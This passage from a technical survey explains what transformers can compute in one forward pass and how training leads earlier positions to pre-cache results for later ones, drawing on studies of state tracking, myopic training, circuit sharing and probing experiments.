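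*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard transformer with fixed precision can handle, at unlimited length, exactly those tracking tasks in which the machine never returns to a state it has left. One such task is noting whether a name has appeared yet. Following a light switch is not, because the switch can return to an earlier position. Higher precision allows more tasks, but it is unknown whether these include every automaton that $TC^0$ circuits can simulate.

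### Following pointers and paths

Doubling can also solve some tasks that are not about automata. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) describes one in which the model must follow a trail backwards through a string of letters. One hop goes from a letter to its most recent earlier occurrence and then to the letter right after that. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so one hop leads to "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops lead to "c".

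A transformer can follow sixteen hops in fewer than sixteen layers by combining hops. Once every position has found where one hop leads, it can look up the hop stored at that place and get a double hop. The next layer turns double hops into quadruple ones. Sanford and colleagues proved that $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, so six layers are enough for sixteen.

They also trained small models on strings of 100 letters with up to 16 hops, and the results closely matched the formula. Four-layer models did well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. The models' attention patterns resembled the doubling method from the proof.

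Checking whether a path leads from one point in a network to another works similarly. Once the model has computed which points are connected by paths of at most four links, it can find all paths of at most eight links by joining them in pairs. The construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* takes $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 18$ layers for $n$ points, or 38 layers for a thousand points. But some of its attention heads must attend to later positions in the text, and it needs $n^3$ blank positions as working space. For a thousand points, that is a billion positions, which is too many to be practical.

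Merrill and Sabharwal also measured what depth and width achieve in practice. They trained transformers on a version of the five-cup task with up to 1,024 steps, then recorded how many steps the best model of each size could track with at least 95 percent accuracy. The fitted curve for models of different depths is

$$L = 4.8\,\log_2 n - 15.8$$

so each doubling of the length costs about five layers. On this curve, six layers are enough for about 23 steps and 24 layers for about 310. Greater width helped much less. For six-layer models, the fit gives about 9 steps at a width of 128 and 30 steps at a width of 1,024.

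### Evaluating a circuit

Combining swaps works because the effect of any stretch of swaps on any row has a short description. For five cups, five digits are enough, however many swaps the stretch contains. For many other problems, nobody knows of such a description.

A text might give some true-or-false input values and then define 1,000 gates, one per line, for example "gate 7 is true if gate 3 and gate 5 are both true". The task is to find the value of the last gate. A person would go down the list and note each gate's value.

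To split the work in half, a second person would have to work out what gates 501 to 1,000 do before knowing the outputs of the first 500. If the second half uses 100 of those outputs, there are $2^{100}$ possible combinations, about $10^{30}$, and a table would need an entry for each. Similarly, the width of the model in the proof by Liu and colleagues grows with the number of states, and a machine with 20 bits of memory has more than a million states.

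Circuits whose gates form only a few levels are easy. For example, a thousand gates in ten levels take ten rounds. Deep circuits are difficult when hundreds of gates depend on each other in sequence and many values are in use at once.

Complexity theorists have a good reason to doubt that there is a cleverer method than a table. $P$ is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$. $NC$ contains the problems in $P$ that a great many processors can solve together in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of $\log n$. Evaluating circuits is among the hardest problems in $P$. If it were in $NC$, every problem in $P$ would be too, and no efficient computation would have to be sequential. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore conclude that even a transformer whose number of layers grows with $\log n$, or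 with a power of it, cannot evaluate circuits in general unless $NC = P$.

Problems that look like the same type of reasoning can differ in difficulty. Suppose a text lists rules such as "if A, then B", and the task is to decide whether some conclusion follows from a known fact. When each rule has one condition, this is the same as looking for a path in a network, and doubling works. If rules can have two conditions, as in "if A and B, then C", the general problem is as hard as evaluating circuits. A long chain of simple implications may therefore take fewer rounds than a shorter argument that repeatedly combines several earlier results.

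### Blank positions

More positions let a model do more computation in parallel. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) found that if the input is followed by blank tokens whose number grows as a power of the input length $n$, a model with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in $TC^0$.

In their construction, each blank position examines one possible combination of input positions. Suppose a model has to determine whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add to zero. There are a million ordered triples, so it could use a million blanks. Each blank looks up its three numbers and adds them, and the last position checks whether any of the sums is zero. Checking all the triples takes the same number of layers as checking one.

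Blanks add no rounds, however many there are. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) includes a related theorem for problems such as finding connected parts of a network. For an input of $N$ tokens, the number of layers still has to grow with $\log N$ if the model is narrow compared with its input and the number of blanks grows no faster than a power of $N$.

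These results hold for idealised transformers, in which attention goes only to the best-matching positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that most such modelling choices don't affect what padded transformers can compute, but that precision and depth do. With a fixed number of bits of precision, the limit falls from $TC^0$ to $AC^0$. Whether language models can learn to use blank positions is a separate, experimental question.

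### Written reasoning

A model that writes down its reasoning gets another forward pass with each token. With five cups, it could write the current order after every swap as one of 120 possible tokens, so each pass would have to perform only one swap. It can evaluate a circuit the same way, writing the value of one gate at a time and looking up each gate's two inputs among the tokens already written. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that with $T$ written tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve.

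Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from different amounts of writing. Here are the main results for an input of length $n$, together with those for blanks and repeated layers:

| What the model has in addition to one ordinary pass | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only problems in $TC^0$ |
| Blank positions, up to a power of $n$ | Exactly $TC^0$ |
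| About $\log n$ written tokens | Still only problems in $TC^0$ |
| About $n$ written tokens | All finite automata, including five cups |
| Written tokens, up to a power of $n$ | Exactly $P$, including circuit evaluation |
| A block of layers repeated about $\log n$ times | All finite automata, and, with blanks, paths in networks |

Later work gives a stronger result for $\log n$ written tokens than the 2023 paper does. A very short chain of thought adds little because there are few possible chains. For example, if the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains, and a parallel circuit could check all of them at once.

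For some problems, layers are much more efficient than written tokens. Tracking five cups through 100,000 swaps takes 17 rounds of combining, but writing down the order of the cups after every swap takes 100,000 tokens, each with its own forward pass. No one knows of such an alternative for evaluating circuits, and writing tokens is the only general method in the table.

Li, Liu and colleagues also tested this with trained models. On shuffles, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, models that answered directly either needed very many layers or failed. Models that wrote intermediate steps succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers.

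### Unproved conjectures and finite texts

Mathematicians have proved the limits for fixed precision. $AC^0$ circuits cannot follow a light switch through arbitrarily long texts, so they cannot track five cups either, because swapping the same two cups back and forth works like a switch. But if precision grows with the length of the text, the claim that one pass cannot track five cups or evaluate circuits depends on conjectures. Nobody has proved that $TC^0$ is smaller than $NC^1$, or even $P$. The lower limits for hops and networks rest on a different conjecture, about many computers that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds. Under this conjecture, the number of rounds they need to tell one large ring of points from two rings of half the size grows with the logarithm of the ring's size. Decades of failed attempts to disprove these conjectures are good evidence for them,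 but a single algorithm could still disprove any of them.

The theorems are also about inputs that grow without limit, so a particular model could still solve a problem for every text that fits into its context window. No fixed number of layers is likely to be enough for five cups and arbitrarily many swaps, but 61 layers are enough for 16,384 swaps, more than almost any document contains. And the theorems concern exact solutions, whereas a language model can lower its loss by being right most of the time.

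The theory is therefore most informative about real models when a problem has no known shortcut. For such problems, the number of steps a model can perform in one pass should grow roughly in proportion to its number of layers, rather than doubling with every few layers added.

### Which method trained models use

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. Liu and colleagues tested this by training models of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, including the one for five cups, using sequences of 100 tokens. For every automaton, at least one model reached more than 99 percent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. However, these are the best results from 20 attempts each, and training was unstable.

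The models' accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. On the light-switch task, it also fell when the number of flips was unusual, which suggests that the models had learned to count the flips and could not classify an unfamiliar count as odd or even. A recurrent network made no such errors.

Li and colleagues trained models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements, then examined their hidden states to see which method the models had learned. Their main tests used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers. They ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, copied hidden states from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained simple classifiers to read the current order from the hidden states at each layer.

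The number of positions with a readable answer grew roughly exponentially with each layer, as the doubling method predicts. It would have grown by only one per layer if the model had worked through the sequence in order, one step per layer. In the copying tests, information about the first rearrangement also spread about twice as far with each layer. Some models used doubling alone. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and used doubling to choose among the rest.

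Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step tracking. This is unsurprising, because a 12-layer model taking one step per layer could not get far into a sequence of 100. The evidence that models used doubling is more informative, especially for three objects, where a method with a fixed number of layers also exists. Sometimes only the order of the training data determined which variant a model learned. Models that used only doubling generally performed better on longer sequences.

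All these models were trained on artificial tasks, with the correct answer given after every step. Similar problems occur in ordinary text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the example of program code in which the next token depends on a variable's value after many lines of changes. But documents seldom state every intermediate result, which can make learning much harder. When Liu and colleagues revealed only a small share of the states during training, transformers often failed to learn the five-object task, while recurrent networks still succeeded. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the doubling method when they read natural language.

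## How training teaches earlier positions to store results for later ones

A model can combine swaps or follow pointers in a few layers only if positions compute partial results that other positions can read. The training loss doesn't directly reward this, because the loss at each position depends only on how well the model predicts the next token there. In "3 + 4 = 7", the model has to predict "=" at position 3, and computing the sum there doesn't help with that prediction. The sum helps at position 4, where the model has to predict "7". Training can still teach the model to compute the sum at position 3, because the loss at position 4 also changes the weights used at position 3.

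### How a later loss changes an earlier computation

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The model uses the same weights throughout the sequence, so changing one weight affects the calculation at every position. To separate these effects, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) treats each position $i$ as having its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$, with the same values in every copy.

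Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$. Because of the causal mask, it depends only on the copies at positions 1 to $j$. The gradient of the total loss is then a sum over pairs of positions:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{j} \ell_j = \sum_{i}\ \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

For the four predictions in "3 + 4 = 7", the terms form a triangle:

| | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 | Loss at 4 |
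|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights used at position 1** | present | future | future | future |
| **Weights used at position 2** | – | present | future | future |
| **Weights used at position 3** | – | – | present | future |
| **Weights used at position 4** | – | – | – | present |

The present terms on the diagonal improve each position's own prediction. The future terms above the diagonal change the calculation at one position to improve predictions at later positions.

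The gradient of a later position's loss reaches earlier calculations through attention. Suppose position 1 has the input 2 and stores $2w$, where $w$ is a weight. Position 2 reads this result with an attention weight of 0.5, so it predicts $w$. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is the squared error, $w = 1$ gives a loss of 4. Raising $w$ to 1.1 lowers the loss to 3.61. Training will therefore raise $w$, even though $w$ doesn't affect the prediction at position 1.

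The strength of this signal depends on how much the later position attends to the earlier one. The attention formula never gives a weight of exactly zero, so even in an untrained model, each position sends some signal back to every earlier position it can read. In deeper models, the signal can also pass through positions in between, and the gradient sums over all these routes. The feed-forward step of the last layer never gets a signal from later positions, because no other position reads its result.

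Because of teacher forcing, the loss terms from later positions can train the model to store useful information at position 3, but not to predict a different token there to make the rest of the text easier.

The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), by janus, had already pointed out that gradients flow back through attention. Commenters on the post attributed any conflict between present and future predictions to limited capacity. A hidden state can hold only so much information, so predicting token $n$ slightly worse can reduce the total loss if it improves the prediction of token $n+m$ by more. With unlimited capacity, the model could store everything without making its current prediction worse. Monea and colleagues tested whether the two uses compete by building a transformer with separate positions for storage and prediction. At every distance they measured, up to 512 tokens,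 losses at later positions contributed a larger share of the gradient at its storage positions than in a standard transformer.

A sequence with 4,096 predictions has 4,096 present terms and about 8.4 million future terms, but most future terms may be tiny, and some may cancel out. Wu and colleagues measured both parts in checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, and found that the present part was larger than the future part throughout training.

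### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A result stored at one position can become useful at another in two different ways, according to Wu and colleagues.

- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something at a position because later positions will need it, even if it doesn't help with the prediction there. Computing the sum at position 3 of "3 + 4 = 7" is an example.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the results that help most with the present prediction are also the ones that later positions need. In a text that begins "The dogs", noting that the noun is plural helps to predict "bark" rather than "barks" as the next word. If another verb follows ten words later, the same note helps there too.

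Wu and colleagues put words like "deliberately" in quotation marks because the difference between pre-caching and breadcrumbs lies in what training rewarded. Pre-caching needs the future terms of the gradient, but breadcrumbs can form without them. Which account fits better depends on the model and the data. A deeper model might compute the sum at position 4 without a stored result, and a different text might need the sum right after the second number.

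### Training with only the present terms

Myopic training leaves out the future terms. The model still reads a text as before, and every position can attend to all earlier ones. But Wu and colleagues copy the hidden states of earlier positions before attention uses them, and let no gradient pass back through the copy. The loss at position 4 can still improve how position 4 reads position 3, including the matrices that turn position 3's hidden state into a key and a value, but it can't change the calculation that produced that hidden state.

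To define the aim of this training exactly, Wu and colleagues call weights $\tilde\theta$ myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

In each term, position $i$ uses the weights $\theta$ and all earlier positions use $\tilde\theta$. The condition means that if we hold the earlier positions fixed, no other weights would give better predictions at the current position, averaged over all positions. Ordinary training is not myopic, because it chooses one set of weights to minimise all the losses and so also adjusts the earlier positions to benefit the later ones.

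The myopia gap is the lowest loss that any myopic weights can reach minus the lowest loss that any weights can reach. It is never negative. The larger the gap, the more a model can lower its loss by pre-caching. When the gap is small, a model can do nearly as well with breadcrumbs alone.

The gap between a myopic model and an ordinary one can be small even when the ordinary model gives up a lot at the present position. Suppose a position has room for only one of two results. The first would lower the loss at that position by 0.20, and the second would lower later losses by 0.50 in total. The myopic model computes the first and the ordinary model computes the second, so the myopic model's total loss is 0.30 higher. If the second result lowered later losses by only 0.21, the gap would shrink to 0.01, but the ordinary model would still give up 0.20 at the present position.

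To detect such compromises in a particular trained model $\theta^*$, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_i \Big(\ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta)\Big)$$

The bonus is the amount by which a second model, trained only to make the current prediction, outperforms the original. The second model reads the hidden states of the original, which is kept frozen, at all earlier positions. In the example, the bonus would be 0.20 in both cases. A bonus near zero means that preparing for later predictions reduces the accuracy of the current one very little, though the model may still pre-cache results when it has spare capacity.

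Spare capacity can also make the myopia gap measured by training two models larger than the gap in the definition. The definition uses the best of all myopic models, and a myopic model may store a result that doesn't help its current prediction, as long as storing it doesn't make that prediction worse. Such storage doesn't add to the defined gap. But myopic training gives no signal to store the result, so it will probably not find such a model and will end up with a higher loss.

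### What the convergence theorem assumes

Leaving out the future terms may not lead to myopic weights. Each update changes the weights used at every position, so as the model learns to read what earlier positions have stored, the stored results change too.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the process settles on myopic weights if the loss is smooth (its gradient never changes abruptly), strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and "forward-biased". Forward-biased roughly means that the loss at a position depends more on the weights used there than on the weights used earlier.

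A model with a single weight shows why the last condition is needed. Suppose the best weight for the current position is one plus half the weight used at earlier positions. If earlier positions use a weight of 0, the best weight is 1. Once the model uses 1 everywhere, the best weight becomes 1.5, then 1.75, and so on, approaching 2. If the best weight were instead one plus twice the earlier weight, it would go 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep growing.

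The theorem shows that the method is sound in a simpler setting, but it offers no guarantee for real transformers because their losses aren't bowl-shaped. Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible because the weights used at earlier positions affect a prediction only through attention, while those used at the current position also act through the feed-forward steps. The larger present gradient in Pythia-410M is consistent with this, but forward bias concerns how gradients change as the weights change, not their size.

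### A task that rewards storing sines

To see whether transformers pre-cache when it pays, Wu and colleagues constructed a task in which the present and future uses of a number have nothing in common. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ from a normal distribution and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

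When the switch is off, the model only has to repeat the current number. When it is on, the model has to multiply each of the ten preceding numbers by ten, take the sine of each result, and add up the sines. For example, a preceding 0.1 contributes $\sin(1) \approx 0.84$. The sum excludes the current number, so $\sin(10x_n)$ is never part of the answer at position $n$ and can only help at the next ten positions.

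The models have two layers, which allow at least two methods:

| | Pre-caching | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1** | Compute $\sin(10x_n)$ | Nothing |
| **Layer 2, attention** | Read the ten preceding sines | Read the ten preceding numbers |
| **Layer 2, feed-forward step** | Output the sum of the sines, or $x_n$ if the switch is off | Compute all ten sines and output their sum, or $x_n$ if the switch is off |

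Pre-caching is much easier for a transformer than brute force. Each position has to compute only one sine, and attention can add them, because the average of ten sines is their sum divided by ten. With brute force, layer 2 has to keep the ten numbers separate until its feed-forward step, because averaging them before taking their sines would give the wrong result. The feed-forward step then has to compute a complicated function of all ten at once.

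Wu and colleagues trained models with hidden states of 128 numbers on 30 million sequences, each 64 positions long. They fitted linear probes, simple regressions that predict a quantity from a hidden state. The correlation between $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ is below $10^{-20}$, so a linear probe can recover the sine only if the model has computed it.

In the normally trained model, the probes found the following:

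- Before layer 1, the hidden state at position $n$ contained $x_n$ but no sines.
- After layer 1, it contained $\sin(10x_n)$, but not the sines of earlier numbers.
- After layer 2, it also contained information about the sines of the ten preceding numbers.

After layer 2, the ten earlier sines all lay along the same direction in the hidden state, as they would if the model stored only their sum. This matches the pre-caching method at each step. The myopic model showed a different pattern, which Wu and colleagues interpreted as a crude attempt at brute force.

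The losses also differ greatly. The table gives the error divided by $p$, because only a fraction $p$ of the outputs are difficult. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| $p$ | Chance that none of the next ten outputs uses a given sine | Loss, normal training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
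| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

With $p = 1$, the myopic model did no better than always outputting zero. In the top row, nine out of ten sines are never used, but the normally trained model still learned to compute them. Position $n$ has no information about which of the next switches will be on, so the model has to store every sine to have the few that will be used.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a transformer can't do well on this task without pre-caching. The experiment supports this for models of this size, but a model with a much wider feed-forward step might succeed by brute force. The task also separates present and future uses far more sharply than ordinary text does. On ordinary text, they found a much smaller gap in a small language model.

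### Circuit sharing

A model can also compute something useless at one position because the same computation helps predict the next token at another. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. It happens because all positions use the same weights. If training teaches the model to compute something at position 15, the model will tend to compute it at position 5 as well, unless it also learns to tell the two situations apart.

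To separate circuit sharing from the other causes, Rofin and colleagues pick one hidden state, $h_i^{(k)}$, and sort the gradient by whether it passes through it. They calculate the gradient of each loss twice, once normally and once with a stop-gradient at that hidden state. A stop-gradient leaves the forward pass unchanged but lets nothing flow backwards through that point. With "sg" marking the second calculation, the parts are

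$$\text{direct} = \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i - \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i^{\,\mathrm{sg}}$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j \ne i} \big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell_j - \nabla_\theta\, \ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}}\big)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_j \nabla_\theta\, \ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}}$$

The three lines add up to the full gradient because the "sg" terms cancel. Positions before $i$ contribute nothing to the pre-cached part, since their losses don't depend on $h_i^{(k)}$.

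For the hidden state at position 3 after layer 2 in "3 + 4 = 7", the direct part is what the model learns through that state from predicting "=", and the pre-cached part is what it learns through that state from predicting "7". The shared part is everything else, such as what the same layer learns from its use at position 2.

Myopic training removes the pre-cached part. Rofin and colleagues also remove sharing by using "untied" training, in which positions up to a chosen point use one set of weights and later positions use another. The later positions can still read the keys and values of the earlier ones. If training is both untied and myopic, nothing that happens after the chosen point can affect the weights used before it.

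### Two majority tasks

Rofin and colleagues tried all four combinations on two small tasks, using two-layer transformers and ten random seeds. In both tasks, a sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three.

In the Majority task, ten more tokens follow the random part. Each is the most frequent token in that part, or one of the tied tokens if there is a tie. After "A C A B A C B A C A", for example, the rest of the sequence is all "A". In Conditioned Majority, the second part instead repeats the token that most often came right after an "A". In "A B C A B B A C A B", the tokens after an "A" are B, B, C and B, so the second part is all "B".

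Before the tenth position, the next token is random and no amount of computing helps to predict it. The table gives the share of correct answers for the first token of the second part:

| | Normal | Untied | Myopic | Myopic and untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| **Conditioned Majority** | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A transformer can solve majority without pre-caching because one attention step is enough. The tenth position can attend equally to all the tokens so far and determine which is most common, using only information already in their embeddings.

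Conditioned Majority requires two sequential attention steps. In layer 1, each position attends to the token before it and stores whether that token was an "A". In layer 2, the position that has to answer attends to all the positions that follow an "A" and computes which token is most common among them. This resembles an induction head, a circuit that language models use to continue repeated patterns by finding what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

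This circuit can't form under myopic training. Storing "the previous token was an A" doesn't improve any prediction in the random part. It helps only when a later position reads that information in layer 2, and myopic training blocks the gradient along that route. Layer 2, in turn, can't learn to use information that isn't stored. Sharing weights across positions doesn't help, because the information has no direct use at any other position where the weights could learn to store it.

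The myopic models still got 76 percent right, far more than the third they would get by picking one of the three tokens at random. Rofin and colleagues don't explain this figure. A random part contains only about three tokens that follow an "A", so ties are common, and guessing the most frequent token overall probably succeeds quite often.

They describe myopic training slightly differently from Wu and colleagues, stopping the gradient after the model computes the keys and values rather than before. The matrices that produce keys and values then learn only from each position's attention to itself, which could handicap a myopic model further. This difference makes the two papers' myopia gaps hard to compare, but it doesn't explain the failure on Conditioned Majority, because in both versions no gradient from a later position's loss can reach the hidden state that would store the result.

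Rofin and colleagues also probed for traces of the useful features in the random part, where they don't yet help. For Majority, the feature was the most frequent token so far, and for Conditioned Majority, it was whether the preceding token was an "A". In both tasks, the traces were weakest in models that were both myopic and untied, and allowing either pre-caching or sharing made them stronger.

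To find out which part of the gradient had produced a feature, they trained each model twice with the same random seed and the same order of data. The first run gave them the final weights $\theta^*$ and a probe direction $w$ for the feature. For any earlier weights $\theta$, the distance from the final version of the feature is

$$R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(w \cdot h_i^{(k)}(\theta) - w \cdot h_i^{(k)}(\theta^*)\Big)^2$$

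During the second run, Rofin and colleagues calculated how quickly each part of every update reduced this distance, and summed the results over the run. In Majority, the feature in the random part came mostly from sharing until the tenth position, where the feature first helps to predict the next token. In untied models trained on Conditioned Majority, the feature came from pre-caching, as the two-layer circuit requires. The normal models showed no clear pattern on this task, and the researchers suspect that these models had learned a less reliable shortcut.

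### Why two accounts are not enough

Circuit sharing fits neither of the original accounts. A shared feature doesn't help the present prediction, so it isn't a breadcrumb in the usual sense, and the model didn't learn it for the benefit of later positions, so it isn't pre-caching. Myopic training can't settle the matter, because it removes only one of the three causes:

| Why a feature appears at a position | Does it help the prediction there? | Can it appear under myopic training? |
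|---|---|---|
| **Direct learning** | Yes | Yes |
| **Pre-caching** | Not necessarily | No |
| **Circuit sharing** | Not necessarily, but it helps predictions elsewhere | Yes |

The myopia gap therefore treats shared features as breadcrumbs, because its definition uses weights that are best for the present prediction on average over all positions. A small gap doesn't mean that each position computes only what its own prediction needs.

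Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to understand, because everything they compute would serve the next token. Sharing weakens this argument. In the Majority task, a myopic model can track the most frequent token for nine positions before that information is useful.

Sharing also makes it harder to interpret probes. Finding a feature that is useless at its own position doesn't prove that the model stored it for later. For example, Rofin and colleagues found such features in a model trained on the board game Othello, and both pre-caching and sharing had contributed to them. The sine task gives cleaner evidence of pre-caching. No position ever needs the sine of its own number, so sharing could not have led the model to compute it.

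The same distinction applies to the shortcuts that let a model follow many steps in few layers. Rofin and colleagues expect that myopic training would make many of these shortcuts impossible to learn, including those described by Liu and colleagues. But this depends on how often the text gives an answer. When the model has to state the order of the five cups after every swap, each position needs its partial results for its own answer, and later positions can reuse them as breadcrumbs. If the text gives the order only once, after the last swap, earlier positions don't need the partial results for their own predictions. The model then has to learn to compute all of them from a single loss at the end, through the future terms of the gradient.

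## How far language models prepare for and plan future tokens

The sine task shows that a transformer can learn to store results for later positions when it could hardly succeed otherwise. It is harder to tell whether models do this on ordinary text, because much of what helps to predict the next word also helps with later words. Some researchers train models without the future terms of the gradient and measure how much worse they perform. Others search trained models for information about words the models have not produced yet, change that information, and check whether the output changes.

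### Early measurements on web text

Wu and colleagues measured the myopia gap with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 4.6 million passages of web text, cut to 64 tokens each:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the current prediction, reading a frozen normal model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
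| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The normal model's loss is 0.12 lower than the myopic model's, so it gives the right token about 13 percent more probability on average. Reading earlier positions has a far larger effect, lowering the loss by 2.05 in the normal model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. The myopic model therefore gets 94 percent of the benefit without any training signal to store anything for later, which is the main evidence for the breadcrumbs account.

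The third row puts the local myopia bonus at only 0.02, so preparing for later tokens hardly worsens the current prediction.

The gap also depended on the position in the text. The myopic model was slightly better at the first few positions, since it could use all its capacity for the next token. It fell behind at later positions, where a normal model could have prepared more material earlier in the text. The sequences were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about preparation across a long document.

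Wu and colleagues then compared eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From the 70-million-parameter model upwards, the gap grew with every increase in size. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models.

The Pythia evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 evidence because Wu and colleagues started with finished Pythia models rather than training them from scratch. They trained these models further, with or without the future terms, on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. The models had already learned to store whatever normal training rewards, and some of that learning may have survived the myopic phase, which would make the gap look too small. But a larger model may have had more to relearn, which would exaggerate the gap's growth with model size.

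### Multiplication

The differences are much larger in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture on 10 million multiplication problems with up to eight digits per number. They used one token per digit and put the lowest digit first, so that the model could work out carries in the order it wrote the answer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Digits in first number × digits in second number | Normal training | Myopic training |
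|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 × 5 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 × 8 | 99% | 26% |
| 8 × 4 | 51% | 41% |
| 8 × 8 | 0% | 0% |

The digits of the two numbers being multiplied are random, so no calculation helps the model predict the next digit while it reads the problem. Partial products computed at these positions are useful only for predicting the answer. Myopic training therefore does not reward computing them, and the answer positions have to do most of the multiplication from the raw digits.

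When the first number has three digits, the answer positions can do this. With four digits they increasingly fail, and the myopia gap reaches 73 percentage points. The gap disappears again on the hardest problems because normal training fails too. A small gap can therefore mean that a task is too easy to need preparation or too hard for preparation to help.

### A larger gap on children's stories

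Rofin and colleagues trained very small GPT-2-like models on 64-token pieces of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The myopic models reached a loss of 3.29 and the normal models 2.53. This gap of 0.76 means the normal models gave the right token more than twice as much probability on average. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching, whereas Wu and colleagues had found it to be a minor factor in small models.

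Model size can't explain the disagreement. In the Pythia experiments, smaller models had smaller gaps, but the tiny story models had a gap six times as large as GPT-2's.

A likelier cause is that the two teams block the gradient at different points. Rofin and colleagues' version also limits what the key and value matrices can learn, so some of the 0.76 may not come from pre-caching.

The texts also differ. Short stories repeat names, objects and events, so preparing for future tokens may help more there than in web passages. A direct test would be to train the same architecture on the same texts with each way of blocking the gradient.

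The two teams' results agree on grammar. Rofin and colleagues trained probes to read each word's part of speech and grammatical role from the hidden states, and the probes worked about equally well for myopic and normal models. Knowing that a word is an adjective helps predict the next word, so direct learning is enough for a model to pick up such features.

The exception was a feature that encoded a token's position in the original story. Each training piece began at a random point in a story, so the model could only infer this position from the content, for example from phrases typical of an ending. Partway through training, pre-caching began to contribute to this feature. This fits the idea that small models learn simple syntax as breadcrumbs but need a signal from the losses at later positions to learn more complex properties of a text.

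### Othello boards and program code

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on 64 squares. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves. Earlier research found that probes can read the board position from its hidden states, but that this internal board is unreliable, especially when two different boards allow the same next moves.

Rofin and colleagues explain this with the difference between direct learning and the other two causes of a feature. At any moment, some squares affect which moves are legal next, and others don't. Probes read the first group more accurately at every layer, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the gradient had contributed to the features, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

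| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-caching | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

For squares that don't matter yet, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero, so the model learns them less well. It still learns them somewhat, because they may matter several moves later (pre-caching) and because the same weights track other squares that matter now (sharing). Sharing probably contributed more than pre-caching, so the whole board shouldn't be treated as something the model learned to store for the future.

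Retraining a large model to trace its features in this way takes too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They split its hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network whose features each tend to respond to one concept. They then removed one feature at a time and divided the total change in later predictions by the change in the next-token prediction. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.01 and later predictions by 0.05 in total, the ratio is 5.

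Features related to program code and other formal text had unusually high or unusually low ratios more often than other features. Strengthening features with a high ratio made the model generate more code and punctuation. This makes sense because, in code, an opening bracket or a variable name can matter many lines later. But the ratio describes what a feature does in the finished model. A breadcrumb can also have most of its effect later, so a high ratio doesn't prove that training rewarded the feature for its later use.

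### Giving storage and prediction separate positions

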